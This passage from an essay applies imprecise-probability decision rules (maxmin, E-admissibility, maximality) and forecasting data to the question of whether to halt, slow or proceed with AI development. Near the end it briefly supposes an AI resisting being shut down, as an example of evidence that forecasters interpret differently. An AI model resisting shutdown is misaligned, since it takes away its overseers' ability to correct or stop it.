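Levi's second stage can produce odd reversals. Suppose the foundation cannot fund present aid and must choose between defence and the split. Both pass the first stage, because the split is better below 43% and defence is better above. The security test then selects the split. If present aid becomes available, the split no longer passes the first stage and the foundation switches to defence, so adding an option it does not choose has changed its choice between the other two.

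Mogensen also objects to E-admissibility itself. An act may be permissible when compared with each alternative separately but forbidden when all of them are available, as slowing is in the three-policy example. Levi accepts this. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, he argues that we cannot always evaluate a choice by comparing options two at a time, because this can fail to show that an option is second worst.

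The security test also restores the influence of the highest estimate. In the three-policy example, Levi's two stages together always select the same policy as maxmin. But Levi treats concern for security as a value judgement, and Elga points out that, under Levi's theory, a person can rationally hold values that add no restriction at the second stage. A minister who halts for security therefore has no grounds to call another minister irrational for proceeding.

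### Refusing a sure gain

Elga's main objection concerns two bets on a proposition H. A person who cares only about money thinks that the probability of H is anywhere from 10% to 80%. They know in advance that they will be offered bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. Nothing will change their opinion of H in between.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
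|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$7.50 | $10 |

Bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60%, and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. The interval includes probabilities on both sides of each threshold, so E-admissibility and maximality permit the person to refuse A and then B. But anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whether or not H is true. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both. Someone with an exact probability for H would always accept at least one, since any probability is either below 60% or above 40%. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities.

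The same thing could happen in AI policy. Suppose a parliament votes on a programme that gains 15 points if AI is benign and loses 10 if it is fatal. The next day it votes on a programme that loses 10 points if AI is benign and gains 15 if it is fatal. Using the working interval, it could reject the first by citing the pessimists and the second by citing the optimists, and so miss the certain gain of 5 points from passing both.

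Schervish and colleagues prove that, under each of the three rules, the bets a person is *required* to take can never add up to a certain loss. The proof does not cover bets that are merely permissible. Suppose we swap the gains and losses in Elga's example, so that each bet either wins $10 or loses $15. The permissive rules allow both bets, because taking the first is best if H is likely enough and taking the second is best if H is unlikely enough. A person who takes both loses $5 for certain.

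Elga includes maxmin among the rules that can permit refusing both of his original bets. But Mogensen points out that maxmin avoids this problem if the person reasons backwards from the second bet. Someone who has taken A will also take B, because a sure $5 is better than a worst case of −$5. Someone who has refused A will refuse B, because its worst case is −$7.50. The first decision is therefore a choice between $5 and nothing. Reasoning backwards does not solve the problem for the permissive rules, because they allow the person to refuse B whether or not they took A.

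Acting on the midpoint of the interval, 45%, would also ensure that the person took at least one bet. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having an interval. The person would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, although the evidence was supposed to be too unspecific to support exact odds.

Huntley and Troffaes describe another approach, which is to list every plan for the whole sequence of decisions and apply the permissive rules to that list. Here there are four plans. Taking both bets is worth $5 at every probability and refusing both is worth nothing, so neither rule permits refusing them. Both rules permit the other three plans, since taking A alone is best below 40%, B alone above 60%, and both in between. The method becomes impractical for long sequences, because ten yes-or-no decisions give 1,024 plans even if no new information arrives along the way.

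Elga doubts that a plan can bind someone who has already refused the first bet. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money, in two situations. In one, she has refused bet A and can now take bet B. In the other, she can take B but there was never a bet A. Taking or refusing B has the same consequences in both situations, so he thinks taking B can't be compulsory in one and optional in the other. He argues that a bare rule against breaking plans would be no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

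He also rejects the proposal that refusing A should narrow the person's interval to between 60% and 80%, which would make B compulsory. Refusing a bet provides no evidence about H. By the proposal's reasoning, someone unsure about the weather who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident that it would rain.

Levi denies that a rational person must justify separate decisions by the same prior, and thinks that requiring this would make probability judgements too rigid. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Other philosophers hold that rationality can require people to keep to a plan, because those who do are better at getting what they want.

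Elga's conditions are as important as his principle for AI policy. The person in his example knows about both bets in advance and learns nothing between them. Decisions about AI are often years apart, and new evidence in between may make it reasonable to refuse two measures that would have been worth adopting together. When the decisions are simultaneous, as in an annual budget, legislators can vote on them as a package.

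Elga's conclusion also would not determine whether to proceed or halt, because he allows that people with the same evidence might rationally hold different exact probabilities. One minister could put the probability of extinction at 1% and proceed while another put it at 60% and halted, and Elga's argument would not show that either was irrational.

### Mogensen and the two charities

Mogensen shows how much maximality can permit. He compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges special experiences for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity saved a young child's life for roughly $4,500. The malaria charity looks like the obvious choice to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money.

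Mogensen thinks the value of saving children's lives is much harder to judge once we count all the consequences. It may increase the population, or parents may respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population might strain the environment more, but it might also produce more inventions. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If that is right, indirect effects could easily outweigh the life saved, and we do not know whether they are good or bad.

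Mogensen therefore thinks that a reasonable set of priors will include at least one under which giving to Make-A-Wish does more good. He admits he cannot prove this and relies partly on intuition. If he is right, maximality does not require an impartial donor to prefer the malaria charity to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse.

E-admissibility gives the same answer when these are the only two options, but may not when there are others. Under a prior on which bed nets do harm by increasing the population, a family-planning charity might do more good than Make-A-Wish. Under another prior, a different specialist charity might do more good. If some charity does more good than Make-A-Wish under each prior, then Make-A-Wish is never best and E-admissibility forbids donating to it, even if no single charity beats it under every prior. Mogensen is unsure whether there are enough effective alternatives for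 this to happen.

He also criticises E-admissibility for ruling out the usual pair of choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, since no single prior supports both. This criticism is weaker than it seems, because each choice is between two bets, and with two options E-admissibility and maximality always agree. E-admissibility would rule out the pair only if people had to justify both choices by the same prior, and Levi denies that they do.

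Donors who try to reduce extinction risk directly, including the risk from AI, face a similar difficulty. Mogensen doubts that maximality would require anyone to support such projects, because there is little evidence that they work. The earlier example avoided this problem by assuming that the safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth. If even one admissible prior implies that the measure would slightly increase the risk, maximality permits doing without it, however high the estimates of p are.

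Mogensen claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out. He infers that people should avoid conclusions that conflict with it. He concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that takes the long-term future seriously, respects the depth of our uncertainty and supports the usual priorities of effective altruists. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum post, objects that he never argues directly that maximality is better than trusting one's intuition.

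Mogensen also finds the opposite view intuitive and is inclined to believe that the usual priorities are right. Someone who is confident that the malaria charity is the better choice can reject his conclusion and infer that either maximality is wrong or the set of priors is too wide.

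## The case against admitting the whole range

Someone who dislikes what the three rules recommend over the working interval can object to the interval rather than the rules. Each rule takes the set of priors as given, and none requires a decision maker to include every published figure.

### Can an opinion be that wide?

In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013), the philosopher Susanna Rinard gave a general argument against the view that a person with no evidence about a proposition should admit every probability from 0 to 1. On the usual reading of a set of priors, a person is more confident of one thing than of another only if every prior in the set makes the first more probable. A set that covers the whole range includes a prior that makes the proposition certain, so the person can't be more confident of anything uncertain than of that proposition. Rinard thinks this conflicts with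 comparisons that people can plainly make.

The working interval, 0.01% to 99%, has the same problem in a milder form. An ordinary die has a five-in-six chance of not landing on six. Someone who adopts the interval can't claim to be more confident of this than of AI being fatal if built at the present pace, because some of their priors give the catastrophe a higher chance than five in six. They also can't claim to be more confident that AI would be fatal than that they will win a raffle with one ticket in 5,000, because some of their priors give the catastrophe a lower chance than that. Anyone who would make either comparison has a narrower opinion than the interval expresses.

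A defender of wide sets can reply that the set records what the evidence excludes, and that the evidence about AI supports neither comparison. Rinard's other argument, that a vacuous set prevents people from learning, does not apply to the working interval. She also doesn't draw Elga's conclusion that rational people need exact probabilities. She conjectures that no formal representation of belief can be both fully accurate and maximally specific. Her argument is therefore a reason to distrust a very wide set, but it doesn't establish where a narrower one should end.

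### Trimming the extremes

The simplest way to narrow the range is to drop the most extreme answers. Some of them are probably typos, and a fixed cut-off stops decision makers from dropping only the answers they dislike. But the middle 90% of answers to ESPAI's general question in 2023 still runs from 0% to 70%. Trimming to that range lowers the top but leaves the bottom at zero, and in the three-policy example it changes nothing under any of the rules.

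A stricter cut-off does change the result. According to Kauk, the answers had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The table compares cut-offs based on these figures with the middle half of the XPT answers. The XPT range comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024).

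| Answers kept | Lowest | Highest | Maxmin's choice | Policies that E-admissibility permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 90%, ESPAI 2023 | 0% | 70% | Halt | Proceed or halt |
| Up to two standard deviations above the mean, ESPAI 2023 | 0% | 62% | Halt | Proceed or halt |
| Up to one standard deviation above the mean, ESPAI 2023 | 0% | 39% | Proceed | Proceed |
| Middle half of AI experts, XPT | 0.25% | 12% | Proceed | Proceed |
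| Middle half of superforecasters, XPT | Close to 0% | 1% | Proceed | Proceed |

If a statistician trimmed the range of estimates, whether humanity should halt AI would depend on whether the cut was at one standard deviation or two. Statisticians usually trim data to keep a few extreme values from distorting an estimate of the middle, and the exact cut-off often matters little for that purpose. It matters a great deal for maxmin and maximality, which depend only on the ends of the range.

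Trimming also ignores the reasons behind an answer. It would drop a 99% from someone who had studied the problem for twenty years and keep a 60% that someone typed without thinking.

### Keeping only the reliable priors

Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, propose selecting priors by how much information supports them. In their example, Miss Julie can bet on three tennis matches. She knows a lot about the players in the first and judges them evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other an amateur, but not which is which. A probability of one half fits all three matches, but for very different reasons, and she might reasonably be willing to bet only on the first.

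Their theory starts from all the priors that the person's knowledge leaves open, and gives each one a degree of reliability, ρ(p). The person chooses a minimum reliability, ρ₀, discards the priors below it, and applies maxmin to the rest:

choose the act a with the greatest value of min { EU(a, p) : p ∈ P and ρ(p) ≥ ρ₀ }

Gärdenfors and Sahlin treat discarding a prior as a risk in itself, because the discarded prior might have been the right one. A cautious person will therefore set a low minimum and keep more priors. In the three-policy example, someone who discards every prior above 40% will proceed and take that risk on everyone's behalf.

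Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, links the choice of priors to the stakes. In *Confidence and Decision* (2013), a person has a series of sets of priors, each containing the one before. The narrow sets reflect opinions the person holds with little confidence, and the widest reflects only those they are surest of. The higher the stakes, the wider the set the person should use, and Hill applies maxmin to that set. Ellsberg's cautious chooser, who trusts a best estimate when betting pennies, behaves similarly.

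Suppose a decision maker's narrowest set runs from 0.38% to 4.75%, the medians for extinction alone in the XPT, and the widest is the working interval. The narrowest set may be good enough for deciding whether to fund one more study of AI safety. But few decisions have higher stakes than whether to halt AI, so Hill's theory requires the widest set there, and maxmin selects halting. The theory gives decision makers a reason to set extreme estimates aside in small decisions, but not in deciding whether to halt AI, where those estimates matter most.

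### Looking for a measure of reliability

To use either theory, a decision maker needs a way to rank estimates of AI risk by reliability. An obvious one is to compare the forecasters' records on questions that have since been settled.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The institute found that experts' accuracy on these questions had no meaningful relationship to their forecasts of long-run risk. Experts who were worried about AI had made very similar near-term forecasts to those who were sceptical. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations between accuracy and forecasts of the various long-run risks were all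 close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament's results don't clearly favour superforecasters over experts. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend.

On AI progress alone, the experts did better. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

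| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results are not a strong reason to give the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk more weight. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may expect more of new technology in general. Even if they do understand AI progress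 better, success with milestones is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, as with ESPAI's respondents.

Other rankings would favour lower estimates. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the XPT participants who best predicted one another's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Members of the public with more accurate near-term forecasts also tended to give lower estimates. But someone can predict others' forecasts well without knowing whether those forecasts are right. Narayanan and Kapoor add that participants in a future tournament could do well by starting from the published XPT medians, which would bring the forecasts closer together without making them more accurate.

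They also give a mathematical reason why track records can't settle arguments about very small risks. Imagine two forecasters who face many questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

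The argument is weaker for larger exaggerations. Under the same assumptions, a few hundred forecasts would expose someone who never went below 40%, the break-even probability for halting. But this only catches people who exaggerate on every topic. A forecaster could be accurate about elections and still be far too high or far too low about extinction.

More questions from the tournament will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The outcome will be some evidence of who understood the pace of AI, but again not direct evidence of who understood the danger.

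Gärdenfors and Sahlin's standard, the amount of information behind a prior, doesn't separate the forecasters well either. Estimates of 0.4% and 60% both rest on arguments about systems nobody has built. A strict minimum for information might exclude both estimates, and a lenient one would keep both.

### Discounting forecasts instead of discarding them

Low reliability can also be a reason to widen an interval. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends methods that separate randomness from ignorance. Lohn illustrates them with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have one, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you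 might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

The same method can discount a forecast. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and an analyst considers the expert 30% reliable. The analyst gives the forecast 30% of the weight, split into 6% for catastrophe and 24% against it, and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is then 6%, and its plausibility is 76%. Gärdenfors and Sahlin would drop an unreliable prior, which narrows the set, whereas Lohn's method turns one unreliable figure into a wide interval.

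Lohn describes two rules that combine experts' assessments by multiplying them together. Dempster's rule then removes the conflicting part and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. The table applies both rules to two forecasters, one who says 0.01% and one who says 99%.

| Reliability of each forecaster | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
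|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Dempster | 1% | 1% |
| 100% | Yager | 0.01% | 99% |
| 30% | Dempster | 23% | 77% |
| 30% | Yager | 21% | 79% |

If the analyst trusts both forecasters completely, Dempster's rule reduces their disagreement to about 1%, and Yager's rule returns the working interval. With less trust, the two rules give nearly the same interval, but it extends well above and below 40%.

Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, so treating the last two rows automatically as sets of priors would be a mistake. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful when they have read the same papers. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give different answers is an important shortcoming.

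Lohn's method may be more useful for finding out what forecasters disagree about. In one study, a group of sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both could have the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe. The sceptics would then have considerable evidence that it won't happen, and the concerned group almost none. To check this, he recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as for a probability.

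### Weighting and averaging

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep every prior in the set but give each one a weight μ(p), and rank acts by

V(a) = Σ μ(p) φ(EU(a, p))

For someone who dislikes ambiguity, the function φ rises less and less steeply, so a loss of expected utility under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another with the same weight. But the choice doesn't depend only on the worst prior.

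If φ is a straight line, the person ranks acts as if they had a single prior equal to the weighted arithmetic mean of all the priors. Many people who want one number from a group of forecasters average the estimates, but they disagree about which average to use. The next table uses five estimates (0.01%, 0.38%, 3%, 10% and 99%). To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds, take the fifth root, and convert the result back into a probability.

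| Average | All five estimates | Without the 99% | With 0.0001% in place of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 22.5% | 3.3% | 22.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Median | 3% | 1.7% | 3% |

In the three-policy example, proceeding is the best choice under all three averages, but the choice of average matters for smaller precautions. A safety measure with a break-even probability of 10% is justified under the arithmetic mean but not under the other two. Averaging therefore leaves part of the dispute it was meant to end, because people must still agree on which average to use.

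The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the pessimist's estimate and hardly at all on how low the optimists' estimates are. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both. A single estimate of exactly 0% would reduce it to zero, a single 100% would raise it to 100%, and it is undefined if both occur, as they do in ESPAI. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, so it would still be 3% if the 10% became 90%.

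Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He is averaging over uncertain quantities in a model, not over forecasters, but the same issue arises in both cases.

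We can't decide how to act just from the conclusion about which world we probably live in. Suppose nine urns contain only white balls and a tenth contains only black ones. If we pick an urn at random and draw a ball, the urn will probably contain no black balls, but the chance of drawing a black ball is still 10%. Likewise, someone who thinks five forecasters are equally likely to have the right probability should use the arithmetic mean of their forecasts.

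The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when the forecasts are all rough readings of the same evidence and none is itself a candidate for the truth. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts with shared evidence, which is equivalent to the geometric mean of odds when the weights are equal and there is no ignorance. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether we average the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely if AI is safe as if it is fatal. The geometric mean gives 0.4% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 2.8% if we average first and 18.5% if we update first. The 18.5% is too high because it gives the forecasters equal weight even after the evidence has counted against the pessimist.

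Weighting can also change the policy without any change in the estimates. If each of the five has equal weight and φ is the logarithm, slowing is worth the same as a sure payoff of 62.0, halting is worth 60, and proceeding is worth 38.7. Slowing is best because it loses less than proceeding if the pessimist is right and does better than halting if any of the other four is. Someone who wants to slow AI down can therefore use the smooth model to defend that policy, but they need to justify the equal weights and the choice of φ.

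### Refusing the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these estimates at all, so they would not trim, weight or average them. They argue that a government has to justify its decisions to the public, and nobody can give it a good justification for any of these numbers. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. We can learn little from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly argues that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction,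 but that this would be a forecast about today's technology.

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. This works reasonably well for asteroids, because scientists can estimate the frequency of large impacts from that of thousands of small ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the XPT report as showing that its forecasters mostly speculated about superintelligence as anyone might.

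Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens, which encourages anyone unsure of a tiny probability to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are reasons for underestimates too, but set these aside because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates and so should have to defend them.

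One argument for trusting the superforecasters more than the AI experts, if one has to choose, is that earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. Later XPT results weaken that argument, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are useful even for unique events and can help with policy. She was a product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so she had both experience with the subject and a stake in it. Another reason to agree with her is that a government that decides against a safety measure acts as though the risk were below the measure's break-even probability, whether or not anyone has written down an estimate. If the government refuses to discuss probabilities, the public can't examine that assumption.

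One reader objected in the comments below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. The essay claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is unclear how anyone can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay.

Another reader questioned whether the probability is well defined. We can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. The p in the three-policy example has the same problem, since a forecaster must still decide how much ordinary safety work "the present pace" includes.

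Rejecting the estimates also doesn't settle what to do. Sunstein likewise starts from unknown probabilities, but concludes that strong precautions can be reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor reach the opposite conclusion because they also hold, as a principle of political legitimacy, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who accepts that principle has a reason to oppose a compulsory halt. But it is less clear that the principle favours AI companies, since people who believe the danger is real could say that the companies are imposing a risk on them because of an equally controversial belief that AI is safe.

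Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they build on this to argue for resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and for making the reduction of uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They prefer policies that remain useful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

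This test is demanding, because a safety measure is worth having across the whole working interval only if its break-even probability is below 0.01%. If it removes a tenth of the risk, its drawbacks can be no worse than a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction. To be worth having even when the risk is zero, it must have other benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, as better defences against cyberattacks or pandemics might. Supporters of almost any estimate could agree on such measures, but accepting only these would rule out every precaution whose sole benefit is to make extinction less likely.

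## What the disagreement between the positions turns on

If a precaution's only effect is to make extinction less likely, its value to someone depends on their estimate of the probability of extinction, p, and is zero only if p is exactly zero. For example, if a measure would cut the risk by a hundredth and extinction would kill 8 billion people, the expected number of lives saved is 0.01 × p × 8 billion, or 80 million times p.

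| Estimate of p | Where it occurs | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Some XPT superforecasters | 0 |
| 0.00002% | Thorstad | 16 |
| 0.01% | Bottom of the working interval | 8,000 |
| 0.38% | Median XPT superforecaster | 304,000 |
| 99% | Top of the working interval | 79.2 million |

If the measure also does as much harm as 1,000 deaths, its break-even probability is 1,000 divided by 80 million, or 0.00125%. When the only alternative is doing nothing, both permissive rules require the measure if the lowest estimate in the set is above that probability, as it is in the working interval. Adding a single forecaster who says zero makes the measure optional under these rules, even if a thousand others say 99%. Maxmin requires it either way, because the worst case for both options is at the highest estimate.

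### Is the lowest estimate really zero?

Thorstad's estimate would also make this measure optional, because 16 lives is far fewer than 1,000. His estimate and zero give different results only for measures that give up fewer lives. If his estimate is the lowest, the permissive rules still require a measure that gives up 10 lives, but if the set includes zero, they never require a measure that gives up anything and has no other benefit.

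Ruling out estimates of zero on principle would not make the measure compulsory again. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder explains that some philosophers accept a "regularity" principle, under which a person may give zero probability only to things that are in some sense impossible. He doubts that rationality requires this. Even if it does, a set that contains every probability above zero has no lowest member, so for any measure with a cost, some prior in the set falls below the break-even probability. The permissive rules require a precaution that costs something only if the lowest estimate is clearly above zero, and regularity doesn't guarantee that.

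It is also unclear how many people who report 0% believe it. Someone who answers in whole percentages will enter 0% for any estimate below 0.5%, and at 0.5% the measure would save 400,000 lives. Rounding could explain many of the zeros in ESPAI. It is a weaker explanation for those in the XPT, where other forecasters entered numbers far below 0.5%.

In 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 sceptics to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. All 11 had given AI extinction less than 1% in the XPT. Nobody said zero. The lowest answer was one in a billion at first and one in a million by the end of the project. The organisers had picked these sceptics partly for the quality of their reasoning, so they don't represent everyone who doubts the danger. Still, their answers are some evidence that people who consider the question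 at length tend to settle on a small number rather than zero. This is of limited help, because at one in a million the measure saves only 80 lives.

The figures above count only people alive today. On Bostrom's calculation, which Mogensen used in his argument about charities, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, most of them in future generations. At Thorstad's estimate, the measure lowers the risk by a fifth of that, so it would be worth 20 million lives instead of 16. Even if the risk were one in 100 billion, the measure would be worth 1,000 lives. If we count future people, then, nearly every sceptic who puts the risk above zero should want the measure.

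Many people distrust arguments in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss outweighs everything else, because anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe could then demand any sacrifice. One response is to treat probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million, as zero. But it is hard to say which probability the threshold should apply to. An estimated extinction risk of 0.01% is well above one in a million, yet a measure that removes a hundredth of that risk has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference between extinction and survival.

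People act on smaller chances than that when they fasten a seat belt for a short drive, and this can be sensible because there are enough road deaths to count. The objection is stronger against a figure like 0.00002%, which isn't based on any such count and could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. If the objection is sound, it supports treating the lowest estimates as zeros, which makes the measure optional under the permissive rules. It doesn't justify forbidding the measure while the set still contains estimates of 3% or 25%.

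### What would the measure change?

So far the forecasters have disagreed about p but agreed about what the measure would do. People can also disagree about how much of the risk a given measure would remove, as widely as they do about p.

On a scale where extinction is a loss of 1, a certain measure adds a loss of 0.001. Maxmin required it when everyone in the working interval thought it would remove a tenth of the risk. If the optimist, at 0.01%, still thinks so but the pessimist, at 99%, thinks it would remove none, maxmin rejects it, because the pessimist's expected loss rises from 0.990 to 0.991. The optimist's expected loss also rises, from 0.0001 to 0.00109. All three rules therefore reject the measure, although the set still includes a 99% chance of extinction.

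A pessimist of this kind could still expect a worldwide halt to remove most of the danger. If so, their estimate is a reason to support a halt but not to support the measure.

The verdict also depends on which opinions the decision maker considers besides the two forecasters' own. Any weighted average of their complete opinions still counts against the measure. But if the decision maker lets p and the removable share vary separately, the set will include a 99% risk of which the measure removes a tenth, a combination neither forecaster holds. The measure is worth 0.098 in that case, so the permissive rules allow it again. Maxmin still rejects it, because the worst case remains a 99% risk that the measure can't reduce.

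Some experts may think a measure would make things worse, perhaps by moving development to less careful companies or by making people overconfident. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to do this. The table adds a dissenter who puts the risk at 50% and expects the measure to raise it to 55%, with the cost still at 0.001.

| Forecasters in the set | Worst expected loss without the measure | Worst expected loss with it | Maxmin | E-admissibility and maximality |
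|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 99%, both expecting a tenth less risk | 0.990 | 0.892 | Requires it | Permit either |
| The same, but the pessimist expects no change | 0.990 | 0.991 | Rejects it | Reject it |
| 0.01% and 99%, both expecting a tenth less risk, plus the dissenter | 0.990 | 0.892 | Requires it | Permit either |
| 3% and 10%, both expecting a tenth less risk | 0.100 | 0.091 | Requires it | Require it |
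| 3% and 10%, both expecting a tenth less risk, plus the dissenter | 0.500 | 0.551 | Rejects it | Permit either |

Under maxmin, the dissenter decides the outcome when the other forecasters are moderate but has no influence when one of them puts the risk of extinction at 99%. This is odd, because the pessimist's high estimate is no reason to think the dissenter is wrong about the measure. Almost every policy has an informed critic who thinks it will backfire, so if the set includes all such critics, the permissive rules will rarely require anything.

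DiGiovanni (2025) warns in *Should you go with your best guess?* that people with indeterminate beliefs may be clueless about how their decisions affect the long-term future. In this example, they could be clueless even if everyone agreed that p was 10% but disagreed about whether the measure would raise or lower it.

The published estimates provide little information about any of this, because surveys usually measure how likely people think extinction is, not how likely they think it would be under each policy. Many forecasters also factor the policies they expect into their answers. The 2023 study had 11 participants concerned about AI as well as the 11 sceptics. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of those six gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination or a slowdown had begun to look more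 likely.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 30% without a proposed law and 20% with it, and gives the law a 60% chance of passing. They will report 24%. A legislator voting on the law needs the 30% and the 20%, and can't work out either from the 24%.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked for some forecasts that depended on policy, then calculated how much each participant should expect to learn about the risk of catastrophe from finding out whether the policy had happened. For compulsory government testing of AI systems before release, the median expected learning was zero among both the sceptics and the concerned. For a six-month pause, it was zero among the sceptics and, among the concerned, about a fiftieth of the value for their most informative question.

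Participants could have given these answers without thinking the policies useless. A pause would probably happen only if something had alarmed governments. A forecaster could think that the pause would lower the risk but that the reason for it was a sign of higher risk, and the two might cancel out. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions. To learn what they thought a pause would do, the researchers would have had to ask about a pause that happened for reasons unrelated to the risk.

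### Can evidence narrow the range?

The odds of catastrophe are 1 to 9,999 at the bottom of the working interval and 99 to 1 at the top, which is about 990,000 times as high. Under Bayes' rule, that ratio will stay the same however much evidence comes in, as long as all the forecasters interpret the evidence in the same way.

Evidence can still settle the choice in the three-policy example by moving the whole interval to one side of the break-even probability, which stays at 40%. To bring the top of the interval below 40%, the evidence would have to be about 150 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is fatal. Eight independent findings, each twice as likely if AI is safe, would be enough, and all three rules would then select proceeding. To bring the bottom above 40%, the evidence would have to be about 6,700 times as likely if AI is fatal as if it is safe, which would take thirteen findings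 of the same strength. If the evidence falls between these two thresholds, maxmin selects halting and the permissive rules allow either choice.

Forecasters often disagree about what a piece of evidence means. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. If they learn that the answer is yes, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine something harmless that meets the wording of the question. The first person's estimate will rise and the second's may hardly move, so their estimates would end up further apart.

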